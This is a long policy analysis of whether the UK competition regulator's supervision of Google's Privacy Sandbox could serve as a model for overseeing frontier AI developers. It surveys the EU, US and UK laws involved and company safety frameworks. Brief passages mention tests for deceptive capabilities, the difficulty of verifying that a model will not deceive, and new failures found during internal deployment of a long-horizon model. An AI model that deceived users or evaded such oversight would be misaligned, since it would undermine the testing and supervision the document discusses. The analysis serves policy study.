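# Can the UK's supervision of Google's Privacy Sandbox serve as a model for frontier AI oversight?

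## What the UK regulator supervised at Google, and why AI is compared with it

From February 2022 to October 2025, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), supervised a planned change to Google's web browser, Chrome. Google wanted to remove third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise the same browser across websites, and replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of advertising tools inside the browser. The CMA accepted legally binding promises from Google, known as commitments, rather than banning the plan or fining the company. It then followed the engineering while Google's staff were still doing it.

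Competition authorities mostly deal with conduct after the fact, and the CMA treated its supervision of the Privacy Sandbox as a trial of a different approach. In a blog post the month it accepted Google's commitments, the CMA (2022) called the work "an ideal opportunity to test" how it wanted to run its Digital Markets Unit, a team for overseeing large technology firms.

Governments now have to design similar supervision for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for federal safety standards and for government examiners who would check that every developer meets them. Very few regulators have tried anything like this inside a large software company, so the CMA's three and a half years at Google are worth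 studying closely.

### Cookies and the advertising that depends on them

A cookie is a short string of letters and numbers that a website gives to a visitor's browser, which stores it and sends it back on the next visit. A first-party cookie comes from the site the person is visiting. A third-party cookie comes from another domain, which can set one because a web page usually includes content from several companies. For example, a newspaper's page may load a social media button from one firm and an advertisement from another, and each firm can set its own cookie. If one advertising company has content on the newspaper's site, a recipe site and a shoe shop's site, it can read its cookie on all three and learn that the same browser visited them.

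Publishers, meaning anyone who sells advertising space on their own site, earn money from that recognition, because an advertiser will pay more to reach a reader who looked at running shoes yesterday. Much of the space is auctioned as a page loads. The auctions are run by ad tech firms, which buy, sell, place and measure online advertising automatically. One kind of platform offers the space for the publisher, another bids for the advertiser, and the publisher's ad server makes the final choice. Cookies also help the advertiser find out whether the reader bought the shoes, limit how often she sees the same advertisement, and spot fake traffic.

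The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) drew on UK data from a randomised trial that Google had run. Publishers' revenue per page view fell by about 70% in the short term when they lost third-party cookies. This probably overstates the loss if all publishers lost cookies together, because those in the trial were competing against others who still had them. In its August 2019 announcement, Google cited studies that put the average fall at 52%.

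Cookies also let companies that a person has never heard of record that person's browsing. Apple and Mozilla had already restricted third-party cookies in their browsers, Safari and Firefox, on privacy grounds. Google said it aimed to end this tracking in Chrome while keeping some of the advertising functions that relied on it. Three of the proposed tools were meant to provide most of those functions.

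Topics helped advertisers show people ads based on their general interests. Each week Chrome looked at the participating sites a person had visited, matched them to a public list of 350 subjects, and kept the top five. When an ad tech firm asked, Chrome shared up to three subjects, one from each of the last three weeks. The firm might learn that someone liked cooking and travel, but not which sites they had visited.

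Protected Audience, which Google first named FLEDGE, covered advertisements like the one for running shoes. The shoe shop could ask the browser to record that a visitor belonged to a group interested in shoes, and to store instructions for bidding. When the visitor later opened a newspaper's page, the browser would run an auction on the visitor's device and show the winning advertisement in a sealed frame that the page could not read.

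Attribution Reporting was meant to let advertisers count the sales that followed their advertisements. The browser would store a note when someone saw or clicked an advertisement. If that person then bought the product, the browser would match the two events and send a delayed report with no information about the buyer. At a rate Google could adjust, it would send random data instead of the real result. A single report therefore couldn't prove what one person did, but an advertiser with thousands of reports could correct for the known share of random ones and still estimate its total sales.

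### How a privacy improvement could harm competition

All of these tools would shift work from ad tech companies' servers into Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had about 49% of UK page views, or around 63% in 2021 when combined with other browsers built on the same Google-led code. Google also sold advertising on its own services and had more than 90% of UK search advertising. It was also the largest ad tech firm. The CMA estimated that it handled between 50% and 60% of the value passing through the platforms on each side of the auction, and at least 90% of publisher ad serving.

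Google's own data was another concern, because the plan left first-party cookies alone. Google could still recognise someone signed in to a Google account on Search and YouTube, while a newspaper would know only what that reader did on its own site. The worry was that Google might use data from Chrome to do for its own advertising business what third-party cookies had done for everyone, and that nobody else could match it. The CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describe this worry in a joint note in the OECD's *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024).

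Google replied to the CMA that other publishers could use first-party cookies too, and that its internal policy kept its use of such data on other companies' sites "extremely limited". The second point did not persuade officials, because Google could change its policy. It had done so before, when it began to allow account data to be combined with activity from other websites, with users' consent.

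The CMA set out three concerns about the plan itself and a fourth about the way Google had announced it:

1. Rivals would lose the ability to track users across sites while Google kept much of it, so rivals' advertising would get worse and Google's would not.
2. Google could engage in self-preferencing, which means running a product so that it favours the owner's other businesses. Chrome would help decide which advertisements people saw and would count the results, in ways no outsider could check.
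3. Chrome's users would have little choice over whether and how Google used their personal data for advertising. Safari and Firefox blocked third-party cookies by default but let users turn the blocking off.
4. Google's announcements had already caused uncertainty. Publishers and ad tech firms heard that cookies would go within two years, without knowing what would replace them, and had started to change their businesses in response.

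These were preliminary views. Accepting the commitments closed the investigation, and the CMA never decided whether Google had broken the law.

Google announced the Privacy Sandbox in August 2019 and said in January 2020 that it intended to remove third-party cookies within two years. The CMA received complaints in autumn 2020 and opened an investigation on 7 January 2021. After two public consultations, it accepted Google's commitments on 11 February 2022. In July 2024 Google replaced its plan to remove the cookies with a plan for a prompt asking users to choose. It dropped the prompt too in April 2025, leaving third-party cookies in Chrome (CMA, 2025). The CMA released Google from its commitments on 17 October 2025. The same day, Google said in its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that it would retire Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting, citing low adoption.

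### How a frontier model is made, and where an outsider could step in

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build an AI model in stages. They first collect and clean an immense quantity of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they process this data on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad general knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this with tests until the results satisfy them. They then add tools and safety filters, deploy the system, and continue to monitor and update it.

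A supervisor of Chrome could ask an engineer what a piece of code was for. But an AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line, so even the developer's own staff have to test the model to find out what it does.

A developer can deploy a model externally, by giving the public or paying customers access, or internally, for use by its own staff and systems, often before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate phases with different safeguards. The safeguards are containment in closed test environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour for internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale for external deployment.

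An outsider could step in at several points, the earliest being during training. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A supervisor could then ask to read that documentation.

Internal deployment is the next point at which a supervisor could step in, and the one where outsiders have had the least say. In an example from the summer of 2026, limited internal use of an OpenAI model built for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had not caught, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. This is the company's own account, and it reflects well on the staff who paused access.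 But a supervisor whose work began at public release would have missed this.

Most outside attention goes to the release of AI models. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, has proposed that companies submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that existing legal duties also apply mainly once a developer releases a system externally.

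The gap in governance of internal deployment has narrowed a little. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* described such governance as apparently absent. A year later, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) pointed to periodic private reports under new laws in California and New York and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They still judged outside oversight to be limited, at a time when developers were increasingly using internally deployed models to automate AI research.

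### Likeness and difference

The Google case was about advertising, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy is strong in some respects. In both cases, many people depend on the technical choices of a powerful firm, and Google is itself an AI developer, which makes the Gemini models. Outsiders also cannot see the design in either case. Companies complained to the CMA that parts of the Privacy Sandbox were a "black box" that nobody outside Google could audit, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, especially those in internal use.

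In both cases, harm would also be hard to reverse. A newspaper that closed after losing its advertising income would not reopen because Google brought cookies back, and a developer that lets the public download a model cannot recall the copies.

The differences between the two cases are at least as important as the similarities. The harm at Google was commercial and would have fallen on firms with money at stake and expert staff. Those firms noticed and complained, and the CMA received 45 written responses to its first consultation alone. A dangerous AI model threatens the general public, who have no such staff. Google had also announced its plan years ahead, whereas an AI developer can start using a new model internally without telling anyone, so outsiders don't know there is anything to complain about.

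AI also develops faster. The CMA took thirteen months from opening its investigation to accepting Google's commitments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, nearly two doublings would occur in the thirteen months before supervision began.

The two sides in the Google case could also argue using the same metrics, such as publishers' revenue per page or sales per pound of advertising. These may be awkward to measure, but everyone agrees on what they mean. There is no agreed figure for how likely an AI model is to deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. OpenAI concedes that safety arguments for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

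Whether the CMA's approach could work at an AI developer therefore depends on which piece of it one has in mind. It had six:

- legal power, which let the CMA make Google's promises binding and go to court if the company broke them;
- written obligations covering how Google designed the tools and used its data;
- monitors from outside, whom the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* names as ING Bank and the specialist firm S-RM;
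- tests of the new tools, with the CMA involved in their design;
- regular reports, most of them quarterly;
- a pause of at least 60 days before Google could remove the cookies.

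## Getting legal power before the design is final

When the CMA opened its investigation in January 2021, Chrome still accepted third-party cookies, and no UK law required Google to ask permission before changing its browser. The CMA relied on the *Competition Act 1998*, a general law that forbids companies from abusing a dominant market position. The Act is ten years older than Chrome and was not written with software design in mind.

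### From a suspicion to a binding promise

The CMA can open a case once it has reasonable grounds to suspect an abuse. According to its decision, it suspected that removing the cookies would probably be an abuse if Google did it without enough outside scrutiny. It also suspected that Google's announcements were probably already an abuse, because they showed the market that Google was determined to go ahead in ways that favoured its own businesses.

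The second part rested on a 2019 judgment about Royal Mail, the UK's main postal company. Royal Mail had announced prices that would have penalised a rival for building its own delivery network. It suspended them before any customer paid, but the communications regulator, Ofcom, fined it £50 million, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld the fine. A dominant firm can therefore break the law by announcing a plan it never carries out.

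Opening a case also let the CMA demand documents from Google, which it did. Google soon indicated that it was willing to offer commitments. Section 31A of the Act allows the CMA to accept them if they address its concerns, and the two sides went through these steps:

1. On 12 February 2021, five weeks after opening the case, the CMA sent Google a summary of its concerns.
2. Google sent a draft on 31 March and, after discussions, a formal offer on 28 May.
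3. On 11 June the CMA published the offer, said that it proposed to accept it, and gave the public 20 working days to comment.
4. The CMA took the main objections to Google, which made a revised offer on 19 November. A second consultation ran for 16 working days and drew 29 written responses.
5. Google made some minor changes, and the CMA accepted the final text on 11 February 2022. It became binding that day.

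The CMA's guidance on its investigations requires at least 11 working days for the first consultation and six for a later one, so Google's critics had longer than the minimum. Under the same guidance, a senior official decides whether to accept an offer and an internal committee must approve the decision, but no judge or minister has to sign it.

While commitments are in force, section 31B bars the CMA from continuing the case, ruling on whether the firm broke the law, or imposing temporary orders on the same conduct. Three exceptions to this bar later gave the CMA most of its leverage over Google.

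### What each side gained

Google avoided a finding against it and admitted nothing. It also avoided a fine, which for abuse of dominance can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Alphabet, Google's parent company, turned over $182.5 billion in 2020, so the maximum was about $18 billion, although the actual fine would probably have been much smaller. A finding would have made it easier for rivals to sue for damages, because UK courts treat such findings as binding.

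Google also avoided the more immediate threat of interim measures, which are temporary orders that the CMA can give during an investigation when it must act urgently to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest. Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group for businesses that depend on the web, had asked the CMA for them in November 2020. The orders could have stopped work on the plan until the case ended. The CMA never ruled on the request, and said that the commitments had made a ruling unnecessary.

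Accepting commitments saved the CMA time and let it influence the design by commenting while Google's engineers could still change it. The CMA estimated that a decision on whether Google had broken the law could take a few years. Such a decision would also have been hard to write, because the effect of the Privacy Sandbox depended on a design that Google had not finished.

The CMA gained legal power over Google's plan early, but it gave up the chance to set a precedent because it never ruled on the plan. Another regulator can copy the procedure but cannot cite the case as proof that changing a browser in this way is illegal.

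### What would have happened if Google broke its word

The CMA could reopen the case if circumstances changed materially, or if it reasonably suspected that Google had broken a commitment or had supplied incomplete, false or misleading information that led to the deal. The commitments referred to this power at several points. For example, if the CMA raised a competition concern in writing and Google did not resolve it within 20 working days, the CMA could take action under section 31B.

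One possible weakness was that a simple disagreement about design is not one of the Act's three grounds, and the commitments could not add a fourth. So the CMA might have had to argue that the disagreement amounted to a change of circumstances or a breach. It said it was confident that it would have the power to act when necessary, but it never had to test this in court.

If the CMA had reopened the case, it could have used interim measures to make Google keep the cookies. But the Act treats commitments as released once the CMA gives such an order or makes a final decision. The CMA would therefore have lost its reports, its monitors and its role in testing by using its strongest power, which made that power more useful as a threat.

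The CMA could also ask a court to order Google to comply, and Google would risk punishment for contempt if it defied the order. But the CMA could not fine Google for breaking a commitment. The CMA (2024) explained in a consultation that the law then provided no administrative fines for breaching most competition remedies. Even the fines for obstructing an investigation were fixed at £30,000, or £15,000 a day, whatever the company's size.

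The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed this from 1 January 2025. The amended Competition Act 1998 allows a fine of up to 5% of turnover for breaching commitments, a daily fine of up to 5% of daily turnover, or both. On Alphabet's 2020 figures, the maximums would be about $9 billion and $25 million a day.

But none of this applied to Google's commitments. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2024* exclude commitments that the CMA accepted before the new rules began, even if the company later varies or replaces them. The CMA's *Administrative Penalties* (2024) confirms this. Throughout the three and a half years, Google could face a fine only if the CMA reopened the case and proved the original abuse.

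### Why a company makes an offer

A company offers commitments when it expects the alternative to be worse. Google faced an investigation that might outlast its two-year deadline for removing third-party cookies. The CMA could also have frozen the work in the meantime and fined Google at the end. Offering commitments let Google continue the work. They were voluntary in that the CMA could not have imposed them, but Google would have been very unlikely to offer them without an open case.

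For AI, the rule means that to get a developer to accept monitors and agreed tests, a regulator must be able to threaten something the developer would like even less. The threat has to be lawful and credible before the negotiation starts.

Under its guidance, the CMA will refuse commitments if compliance would be difficult to check or if closing the case would weaken deterrence. It is also very unlikely to accept them for secret cartels or serious abuses of dominance. The CMA reasoned that an outside monitor would make Google's compliance visible. An AI developer's promise to keep a model off its internal systems until certain tests were complete could probably meet the same standard, but a promise that the model would never deceive anyone could not, because nobody knows how to verify it.

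### Whether dominance can support a safety regime

The CMA needed little evidence to suspect that Google was dominant in browsers. Chrome's share of UK page views had held steady for three years, well above the roughly 34% held by Safari, the next largest browser. Web developers often built pages to work best in Chrome. New browsers had stayed small, and publishers could not choose which browser their readers used.

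This case would be much harder to make against a frontier AI developer because several companies sell competing models and many customers can switch between them. If one company did become dominant, competition law would cover that company but not a smaller one with a more dangerous model.

The concept of abuse is also a poor fit. It covers harm to competition and, as the CMA's concern about Chrome's users shows, unfair treatment of a firm's own customers. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have dealt with the model's developer. Competition law could even hinder safety, because rival developers who agreed to delay a risky kind of model might break the same Act's ban on agreements that restrict competition.

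The UK's 2024 Act lets the CMA avoid arguing about dominance in every case. SCL's *Digital markets and competition law sections of DMCC Act in force* (2024) describes how the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose rules on its conduct. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking those rules, or commitments about them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table*.

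This is a better power than the CMA had over Google in 2022, since it doesn't depend on the company making an offer. However, it still applies only to companies with market power. When the CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included the AI-written summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant, for reasons unrelated to whether Gemini was dangerous.

A safety regime needs a trigger based on the model itself. The EU and US states have mainly used the amount of computation used in training. A developer knows that figure before releasing a model, or even before training it, but an efficient developer may build a dangerous model below the threshold. The US government has instead chosen to measure what a model can do.

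### The law for frontier developers in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers. It puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds more for models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

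These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

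Article 93 of the AI Act closely resembles the UK procedure under section 31A. Before requiring a provider to act, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the provider then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Unlike the UK procedure used with Google, Article 93 doesn't depend on the company being dominant, and the sanctions are much stronger than those the CMA had. Its main limitation is in overseeing models deployed internally, because the Act's duties centre on models that a company places on the EU market.

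Companies may already be bargaining with the Commission's enforcement powers in mind. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. That was two months before those powers began.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size.

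New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York dropped that ban when it amended the Act to match California's law.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars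 reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing.

The clause reflects a legal limit as well as a political choice. The order does not rely on any existing statute, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme without statutory backing.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice, the models were unavailable everywhere for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

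By then, OpenAI knew what could happen if it did not cooperate. On 26 June it confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. It added that this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the restricted release as a sign that Anthropic had not been a special case. The voluntary framework was reportedly complete in early August, but the government declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". In mid-October Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered.

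Export controls are a powerful way to stop a model, but they are poorly suited to supervising one because they are designed to control what foreigners can obtain. They don't regulate how a developer tests a model that only its own American staff use.

The UK has no dedicated statute for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement and has no legal power to demand access or delay a release. The UK therefore could not supervise a frontier model on safety grounds as closely as it supervised Chrome's cookies.

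| Regime | Who is covered | What is binding | Who can demand information | Who can stop a release | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK competition law, as used with Google | Firms suspected of abusing dominance | Any commitments the CMA accepts | CMA | CMA, through interim measures if it reopens the case | Court order; fines only for commitments accepted since 2025 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | The Act; the Code is voluntary | European Commission | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
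| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million revenue | Publishing and following a safety framework; reports | State emergency office receives set reports | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Similar duties | New state office receives reports | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
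| US Executive Order 14409 | Models the NSA's director selects | Nothing | Nobody; developers volunteer access | Nobody | No penalty in the order |
| US export controls | Models the Commerce Department restricts | The restriction | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Civil or criminal penalties |
| UK law specific to frontier AI | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody; testing is by agreement | Nobody | Nothing |

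### Bargains, legislatures and courts

One objection to commitments is that a regulator and a company can agree on rules that no legislature has voted for and no court has examined. The CMA approves commitments itself. The law firm Steptoe, in *Are Commitments Gaining Favor in UK Cartel Cases*, likens them to US consent decrees, but a federal judge has to approve those in government antitrust cases.

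Events in the United States in 2026 show how badly this can go. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and raised the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic over an earlier dispute about military uses of its models. Whether or not that is right, a company in Anthropic's position had no published standard to cite. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

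The CMA's procedure was much better than this. The Act limited what the CMA could ask for, since every commitment had to address a competition concern. The CMA published those concerns along with each version of the offer, and outsiders got two chances to object. They could also have appealed. In 2014 the travel search site Skyscanner won such an appeal, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal quashed commitments on hotel bookings because the regulator had not properly considered Skyscanner's objections. Appeals are the weak point for AI, because they require somebody with a direct interest and a legal budget, which ad tech firms had but the general public usually lacks.

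The argument for commitments is that they are faster to put in place and easier to revise than legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the legislative process. The Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after its proposal. The CMA reached a deal with Google in thirteen months, and section 31A allowed the two sides to change the terms later without new legislation.

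That comparison is slightly too favourable to the CMA, because it leaves out the time it took to create its legal power. Section 31A, which provides that power, had been in the Competition Act since 2004. A UK or US regulator that wanted to bargain with an AI developer over safety would first need a legislature to pass a similar provision. The European Commission already has one in Article 93 of the EU AI Act.

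## Writing obligations for a design that keeps changing

When the CMA accepted Google's commitments, Google was still designing the Privacy Sandbox. A promise about one tool could have become useless once Google replaced that tool. Google did replace one during the negotiations. Its November 2021 offer listed FLoC, which would have grouped browsers with similar browsing habits. By February 2022 Google had replaced FLoC with Topics, and the final text listed Topics instead.

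The text that Google (2022) submitted on 4 February therefore relied on a fixed purpose and broad definitions. It listed the tools in an annex, which Google had to keep up to date.

### The purpose and the criteria

The stated purpose was to address the CMA's first three concerns, about unequal tracking, self-preferencing and users' choice. Because the purpose described harms rather than tools, it applied to Topics as it had to FLoC.

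Google also promised to take five factors into account when it designed, built and evaluated the Privacy Sandbox:

1. privacy, including compliance with data protection law
2. competition in digital advertising, especially between Google and other companies
3. publishers' ability to earn money from advertising, and advertisers' ability to buy it cost-effectively
4. users' experience, including how relevant advertisements were and how much control people had over their data
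5. technical feasibility, complexity and cost to Google.

These criteria included Google's own costs as well as harm to others, and they could easily conflict, but the commitments gave them no weights or pass marks. In Attribution Reporting, for example, sending more random data would protect users better but make advertisers' sales figures less accurate. The commitments did not specify how much accuracy Google could sacrifice or how much revenue publishers could lose.

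The case for leaving out numbers was reasonable. Nobody knew in February 2022 how well the tools would work, and a limit written for FLoC might have made no sense for Topics. The CMA could also judge the finished design as a whole during the pause before Google removed the cookies. Until then, Google had to record how it applied the criteria in key design decisions, and an outside monitor reviewed those records. The monitor could see whether Google had considered publishers' revenue, but neither Google nor the publishers could know in advance what result would be good enough.

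### Definitions that were hard to get around

The commitments covered the tools in the annex and "any successor technologies having the same objective", so Google could not escape them by renaming Topics or replacing it with something similar. They used the same kind of wording for the main advertising products. They also defined "Google" as the whole corporate group, so the company could not avoid its obligations by handing the work to a subsidiary.

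The definition of removing third-party cookies included clearing them more often than every 90 days. Otherwise Google could have kept cookies in Chrome but deleted them every night, making them nearly worthless to advertisers without triggering the pause.

The commitments also included a general clause against circumvention, in which Google promised not to get around any commitment, directly or indirectly, through action or inaction. The clause was useful against tactics nobody had foreseen, but it only protected obligations set out elsewhere in the text, so Google did not breach it by doing something the commitments didn't cover.

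### Limits on Google's data and its own products

Google accepted three limits on the personal data it could use to target or measure advertising once Chrome stopped supporting third-party cookies:

- It would not track people using their Chrome browsing history.
- It would not track people using data from its customers' Google Analytics accounts, which record what visitors do on those customers' websites.
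- When it sold advertising on other companies' sites, it would not track people using data from its own services, or using their activity on unrelated websites.

The third limit did not apply to advertising on Google's own sites. Google could still use data from Search and YouTube accounts to choose the advertisements on those sites, which was a large part of what worried its rivals.

The ban on self-preferencing was broader and applied from the start. Google promised not to design or implement the Privacy Sandbox in ways that distorted competition by favouring its own advertising business. If it removed a function from Chrome, its own advertising products would lose that function too. If a rival gave the Chrome team confidential information, Google could not use it for another purpose.

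### What public consultation changed

Google's first formal offer, made in May 2021 and published by the CMA in June, already had the purpose, the criteria, the data limits and the ban on self-preferencing. The CMA's *Notice of intention to accept modified commitments offered by Google* (2021) lists what changed by November, after the first consultation. The main changes were:

- Google would test every proposal whose effects it could measure, rather than only the replacements for cookies.
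- It would not cut off certain other information before it removed the cookies. For example, it would not hide visitors' IP addresses without making reasonable efforts to help websites fight spam and fraud.
- It clarified the data limits and said that it intended to use the new tools in the same ways as other companies.
- It gave more certainty to companies building rival tracking technologies. Until the cookies were gone, it would not add new restrictions on those technologies to its main advertising products, except in exceptional circumstances or if the law required it.
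- It would publish a process for hearing outsiders' views and report to the CMA on how it had taken them into account.
- A monitoring trustee approved by the CMA would check compliance.
- The commitments would last longer, for six years.

The second change closed a serious gap. Advertisers can use IP addresses and other browser details to recognise people without cookies, so Google could have weakened its rivals by restricting access to those details while it waited for permission to remove cookies.

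The CMA described the changes between November and February as minor. In November, the introduction described the Privacy Sandbox as an initiative to enhance privacy, but the final version said only that this was its "stated aim". A new footnote added that neither the CMA nor the ICO had reached a conclusion on its effects on privacy. A regulator that signs a company's text should be equally careful not to endorse the company's claims about its product.

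### Where the text stopped short

The data limits were to begin only when Chrome ended support for third-party cookies. This made sense given the CMA's concern that Google would gain an advantage once its rivals lost those cookies. But Google controlled when that would happen, and because it never removed the cookies, the limits never began.

The commitments also left out advertising in Android apps, because they covered only changes to Chrome and advertising on the web. Later in February 2022, Google announced a separate Privacy Sandbox for Android apps, which raised similar questions about who would be able to track users. The commitments did limit Google's use of personal data from its Android services for advertising on other companies' websites, but they gave the CMA no role in how Google redesigned advertising inside apps.

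### What AI developers promise

A regulator could start from the safety frameworks that frontier AI developers have already written. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. It has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

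One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A developer's models would cross it if they could replace all of the developer's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation was a plausible cause. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it excluded cases where AI was helping a great deal but overall progress was not speeding up. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

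In November, Anthropic told potential investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. But some of the policy's promises apply when a particular model crosses the threshold, so a supervisor would need to know which statement counted.

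Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It sorts models into tiers, and the top tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI uses tests and "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier.

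These thresholds can have consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the company's systems (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

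Google could propose changes to its commitments, but the CMA had to accept them. Anthropic and OpenAI can change theirs without an outsider's consent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. At OpenAI, the legal team oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and presents important ones to two boards or their committees. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish its reasons.

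*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, acknowledges that it had been easy to think the company had bound itself to pause in some circumstances, when it had always been able to revise even its key commitments. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about this than to leave promises in place that it would not follow in practice.

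Some of these promises could become binding with little editing. Anthropic says it will publish a risk report every three to six months, and will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A regulator can check whether the company meets these deadlines. It would be harder to enforce a promise to make a "strong argument" for safety, or to keep risks at "acceptable levels", because the company decides what is strong or acceptable. A regulator would at least need the right to disagree and to veto changes to the text. Companies may also promise less once they know that someone can hold them to it.

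### Why equal treatment is easier to check than safety

Google's promise to treat its rivals as it treated itself gave the CMA a standard for judging Google's conduct. If Google's advertising products could get information from Chrome that rival products could not, Google had probably broken the promise. Officials could identify this difference in access without deciding how much tracking was desirable.

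This standard has weaknesses. Removing cookies for everyone would have been equal treatment, but it would have hurt Google's rivals more because Google had other data, so the CMA also needed the data limits. The standard also allows changes that harm everyone equally.

"Be safe enough" gives a regulator no such comparison, and there is no agreed measure of danger to use instead. Anthropic's policy attempts a comparison between companies. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their efforts, delaying its own models if necessary. But it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition is met. A regulator with access to several developers might do better, but the comparison would not help if all of them were careless.

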